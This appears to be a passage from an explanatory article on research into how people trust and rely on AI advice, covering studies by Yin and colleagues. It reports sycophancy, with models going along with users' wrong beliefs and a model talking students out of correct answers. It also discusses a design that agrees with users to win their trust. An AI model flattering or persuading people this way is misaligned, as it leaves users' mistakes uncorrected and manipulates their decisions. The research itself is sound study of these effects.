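A language model can argue for its answer, which the speed-dating classifiers could not do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still learn to discount an unreliable model when it argues for its answers. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired. In one experiment, the researchers had it argue for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

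When students got feedback after each question, the model persuaded 67% of them to abandon that correct answer if the model had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So accuracy affects people's trust in language models too, provided they can observe it.

This also fits Lu and Yin's account. Whether reliable or not, the model agreed with students on two of the first four questions and disagreed on two, so students who judged it by how often it agreed with them could not have told whether it was reliable. But the experiment kept agreement constant, so it doesn't test whether agreement raises reliance.

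In another experiment without feedback, students rated a consistently wrong model as wrong more often than a consistently right one, but on the final question the wrong model persuaded them about as often as the right one (89% against 90%). Again, people's opinions of a model poorly predicted whether they followed it.

Conversation also made the advice more persuasive. Across all conditions, Jones and colleagues found that the model persuaded 42% of students when it discussed the final question with them and 17% when it gave a one-line hint that named an answer. The workers in Yin's experiments saw something much closer to the hint, so her results may understate how readily people follow a language model.

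There is less evidence on stated accuracy, and Jones and colleagues knew of no research on persuasion by language models that had systematically varied it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes experiments on other cues that users of these models get. In some, expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a model, and in others, citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

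Agreement may be a worse guide for users of language models than it was for Lu and Yin's workers. The speed-dating models' predictions didn't depend on the worker's answers, but a language model may agree with a user because the user has already stated an opinion, a tendency called sycophancy. Such agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which seven families of models went along with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

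People may still trust a sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported more trust in both the ability and the integrity of such a model. This effect on self-reported trust is not universal. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which it depended on the task and on how the model expressed its agreement.

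*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model made more accurate decisions on average when there was a correct answer. The model also made their choices less polarized. Making it more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarization, but the useful information in its answers still outweighed the flattery.

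## Designing AI advice around how people use it

A person advised by an AI model often does worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A doctor who diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, advised by a model that gets 85% right, might end up at 78%, which is better than before but worse than the model alone. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), Amin, Yin and Khanna call this a recurring failure and cite, among other work, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Much of Yin's recent research tries to close the gap by fitting the advice to people's habits.

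A designer first has to predict when people will take advice. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) used cumulative prospect theory, a theory from behavioral economics about how people weigh gains and losses and misjudge probabilities. They found that people tend to distort their confidence in a decision when considering whether to take a recommendation. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* added trust that changes over time, using a hidden Markov model. Yin had earlier fitted the same kind of model to workers' responses to bonuses. In *Mix and Match*, Lu and colleagues (2024) grouped people by how they adopt recommendations. Mahmood, Lu and Yin went a step further in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), using such predictions to train the AI model itself. They assumed that people keep their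 own answer when their confidence is above some threshold and otherwise take the model's.

### Why one model can't do both jobs

Under the 2024 rule, unsure people take a model's advice no matter how often it has contradicted them. Amin, who is the Mahmood of the 2024 paper, and his co-authors added trust to the rule:

- If people feel sure, they keep their own answer.
- If they feel unsure, they take the model's answer with probability r and otherwise keep their own.
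- r is 1 minus the share of "sure" cases on which the model disagrees with them.

A model that contradicts someone on 40% of the cases they feel sure about therefore has an r of 0.6, whether or not the model was right. The rule draws partly on Lu and Yin's 2021 finding that people without feedback judge a model by whether it agrees with them.

If the rule is correct, advice can't change people's decisions when they already feel sure, but it does affect their trust. When they feel unsure, advice can change their decisions, so it needs to be right. The best advice would agree with people where they feel sure and correct them where they don't. The paper's terms for these two aims are "alignment," which here means only agreement with the user, and "complementarity."

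An invented example shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose a person feels sure about half of all cases and is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Without advice, they get 75% right overall. With advice, their accuracy on unsure cases is

r × the model's accuracy + (1 − r) × the person's accuracy

| | Model's accuracy on unsure cases | Disagreement on sure cases | r | Person's accuracy on unsure cases, with advice | Overall accuracy |
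|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary model | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 72% | 81% |
| Agreeing model | 62% | 5% | 0.95 | 62% | 76% |
| Both combined | 80% | 5% | 0.95 | 79% | 84.5% |

The complementary model gives good advice, but the person ignores 40% of it. The person takes nearly all of the agreeing model's advice, which is barely better than their own judgment. Combining the two models gets close to 85% accuracy, the most this person could reach with a model that is 80% accurate on unsure cases.

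Disagreement also lowers accuracy more when the model is better. If the complementary model disagreed on another 10% of sure cases, overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point. The same change in the agreeing model would lower it by only a tenth of a point, because the person loses almost nothing by ignoring that model.

Amin and colleagues use simulated college admissions to show the difficulty of training one model to do both jobs. Each applicant has a test score and a grade average, both between 0 and 1. For applicants from a privileged group, whom evaluators feel sure about, the right decision depends 75% on the test score and 25% on grades. For applicants from an underprivileged group, whom evaluators feel unsure about, the weights are reversed. In either group, the right decision is to admit applicants whose weighted total is at least 0.5.

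An applicant with a test score of 0.8 and a grade average of 0.3 would have a total of 0.675 in the first group and be admitted, but a total of 0.425 in the second and be rejected. A model that sees only the score and the grades must give the same answer in both cases, so if it agrees with the evaluators about the first group, it is wrong about the second.

For logistic regression, a standard method that weights and adds up features like these, Amin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can become severe. As a model gets closer to the one that agrees best with people, each further bit of agreement reduces accuracy by more on cases people are unsure about. This loss grows without limit if the two aims keep conflicting, and it grows faster when people are often wrong about things they feel sure of.

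The proof doesn't rule out a single model that can tell the two groups apart, since that model could use a different formula for each. In most of these simulations, the researchers gave the combined system the information needed to distinguish the groups but didn't give it to the single model, which accounts for some of the difference between them.

### Combining two specialists

The proposed solution trains two specialist models. The complementary specialist learns the correct answers, with most weight on cases where people feel unsure. The agreeing specialist learns to predict people's own answers, including their mistakes, with most weight on cases where they feel sure. For each new case, the system shows advice from only one of them.

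Ideally the system would account for whether the person feels sure, but that is hard to measure. Amin and colleagues use what they call a rational routing shortcut, which shows the advice of whichever specialist has the higher confidence. The agreeing specialist's confidence is its estimated chance of matching the person, and the complementary specialist's is its estimated chance of being right. If these are 95% and 70%, the person sees the agreeing specialist's answer.

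They prove that the shortcut does nearly as well as knowing how people feel if the confidence estimates are accurate and the agreeing specialist is always more confident on sure cases. The second condition comes close to assuming that the shortcut works, so the proof is less reassuring than it seems.

Another proof gives a minimum for how much two specialists reduce the error, compared with the best single model:

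gain ≥ ½ × κ × μ × p(1 − p) × D²

Here p is the share of cases people feel sure about, and D is how far apart the two specialists are. κ is twice people's accuracy on sure cases, minus 1, and μ measures how quickly errors grow as a model moves away from the best settings. The p(1 − p) term is 0.25 when people feel sure about half the cases and 0.09 when they feel sure about 90%, so two specialists help most when both kinds of case are common. The proof uses a simple weighted average of the two errors instead of the full reliance rule, so it is only a guide to what happens under the full rule.

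### A test without live users

Amin and colleagues tested the system on photos of five everyday objects, such as gas pumps and parachutes, and five breeds of dog. People usually recognize the objects with confidence and struggle with the breeds. In an earlier pilot study, people gave 4,644 labels for 500 of the photos. The researchers used these labels to simulate people's answers and used agreement between labelers as a stand-in for confidence. A neural network estimated how confident people would be about the remaining photos. The researchers then used the reliance rule to simulate whether a person would take the advice on each of 4,054 test photos.

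Without advice, the simulated people got 65.1% right.

| Source of advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single behavior-aware model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, with people's confidence known | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Both specialists, with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

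The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the behavior-aware one, or about six and four percentage points. With advice from the agreeing specialist alone, people did worse than with no advice, because they trusted a model that was less accurate than they were on the hard photos.

The recorded labels make the simulated people's mistakes realistic, and the test shows that the shortcut can work without access to anyone's confidence. But the people who labeled the photos had no AI advice, so the simulated effect of disagreement on trust comes entirely from the rule. The test shows that the system would help people who behave as the rule predicts. Only an experiment with live users could show whether people do behave that way.

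There are reasons to doubt that they always would. In Lu and Yin's experiments, earlier agreement had no detectable overall effect once people learned how accurate the model was, so the rule probably fits best where feedback is scarce. People also don't always keep answers they feel sure about. In a study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 talked many students out of correct answers they had been very sure of.

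People may have done better simply because they got more accurate advice. The table shows that the combined system on its own was almost 13 points more accurate than the standard model. The researchers had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that people could still contribute. A comparison with a standard model that was also 82.6% accurate would show how much the agreement itself helps.

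The combined system also did 7.5 points better alone than with a person making the final decision, so the problem the paper set out to solve remained in this test. The gap might not matter where a person has to decide for legal or ethical reasons.

A system that agrees with people to earn their trust also leaves their confident mistakes uncorrected, and might make them even more confident. Users might object if they knew the system had chosen some of its advice because they were likely to agree with it. Such influence can be hard to spot. Zhuoyan Li and Yin found in 2024 that altered explanations can sway people's decisions without their noticing.

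### Questioning the person's reasoning

*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. The paper's system questions people's reasons, even when they feel sure, and never shows them the model's answer.

Participants saw eight facts about a house, such as its living area, age and kitchen quality, and judged whether it had sold for less than $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or more. They also chose the facts that supported their answer and rated their confidence. The model then calculated the likelihood of that answer from those facts alone, and how much adding or removing one fact would change it. The system treated a change of more than four percentage points as worth raising.

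Suppose someone predicts a high price for a house because it is large and has a good kitchen. From those facts alone, the model puts the chance of a high price at 70%, but adding the house's age lowers it to 50%. The system first asks how the age would change the person's confidence, then shows the model's figures and how often similar houses in its data sold for a high price. It also points out facts that weaken the person's case and gives the best argument for a different price. The person can revise their answer after each stage.

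The study had 402 participants in four groups. One group worked alone, one saw the model's recommendation with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against every possible answer, and one used the critical-thinking system. Each participant judged ten houses under their group's condition, and the model was right about eight of them.

People using the critical-thinking system matched the model's wrong predictions 54% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw recommendations. But they also failed to match its correct predictions more often (28% compared with 20%). Some of this difference may come from not seeing the model's answer. Tian and colleagues report no significant drop in over-reliance compared with another group that didn't see the model's prediction but saw evidence for every answer.

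Seeing recommendations or evidence for each answer made people more accurate than working alone. The critical-thinking system had no detectable effect on accuracy, perhaps because it led people to reject the model's correct answers as well as its mistakes. Compared with people shown recommendations, those using it followed about 0.25 fewer of the model's wrong answers per ten houses, but also about 0.63 fewer of its correct ones. At those rates, it would improve accuracy more than recommendations only if the model were right less than about 62% of the time. That threshold is probably too high, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

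People who used the system also reported more mental effort than any other group, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would rather have had a direct recommendation. Those who preferred the system liked thinking for themselves first. The researchers found no sign that it helped people learn to judge houses without assistance.

It reduced over-reliance mainly among people who knew more about real estate, had a degree or said they were very familiar with AI. People who called themselves very familiar with AI also did better with it than without any help on a measure that counts each price category equally. But only 93 people across all four groups described themselves that way, and those of them who worked alone did unusually badly. With five characteristics and many outcomes to compare, some differences would probably appear by chance.

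Tian and colleagues suggest using the system where people must justify their reasoning, as in medical diagnosis or financial auditing, or where the model is often wrong. For quick, low-stakes decisions with a reliable model, they think a plain recommendation may be better.

### Discussing a decision with an AI

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), which appeared at CHI 2025, Ma, Zheng and colleagues, including Yin, asked participants to predict whether a graduate program would admit simulated applicants. The researchers chose cases so difficult that the model was right only about half the time.

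The person and the AI each rated how much every part of an application helped or hurt the applicant's chances, and could then discuss their differences in a chat. The AI's ratings came from a simple statistical model trained on simulated applications, and the language model GPT-3.5 conducted the conversation. To keep GPT-3.5 from inventing facts, the system looked up figures in the training data and instructed it to stay consistent with them.

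The AI could also change its ratings. Its new rating was an average of its old one, weighted by the AI's certainty, and the person's, weighted by the strength of their argument. The language model scored that strength on qualities such as clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission and the person thinks they subtract 5. If the AI's certainty is 0.8 and the argument scores 0.4, the AI's new rating is +7. Under this formula the AI can only move toward the person's view, even when that view is wrong.

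The study compared 48 people who used this system to discuss cases with 51 who saw a recommendation and explanation, and 54 who worked alone. The discussion group got 59.8% of cases right, against 52.4% for those who saw recommendations. They accepted 47% of wrong recommendations, against 65%, and did not reject detectably more of the correct ones (32% against 29%). They also did slightly better than people working alone, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

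The improvement depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates with a model that was right 80% of the time, those who discussed the cases would get about 65% right and those who saw recommendations about 64%. Nobody knows whether the rates would stay the same on easier cases, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the benefit would carry over. Each person also judged only four applicants, and none of the participants were recruited as admissions officers.

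Discussion also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 seconds with a recommendation and 23 seconds alone. People who discussed cases trusted the AI less, perhaps because the conversations exposed its faults. The model favored American applicants over Asian ones, and 15 of the 48 people noticed a bias. Of the 48, 43 thought the discussion had helped them make a more informed decision, though some thought the AI changed its position too readily and others found it too stubborn.

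### Public statements on AI

Yin's public statements are mostly about how people make decisions with AI. In her 2024 symposium talk, she proposed that designers assess how well people make a decision before choosing how to present the AI's recommendation.

The fairness project that Yin began co-leading in 2021, partly funded by Amazon, studies the effects of AI decisions over a longer period. A rule that seems fair today can do harm later. For example, a lender might approve the same share of applicants from two groups, but if many borrowers in one group can't repay, their credit records will suffer and they will find it harder to borrow again.

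Yin does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on wider risks from AI.
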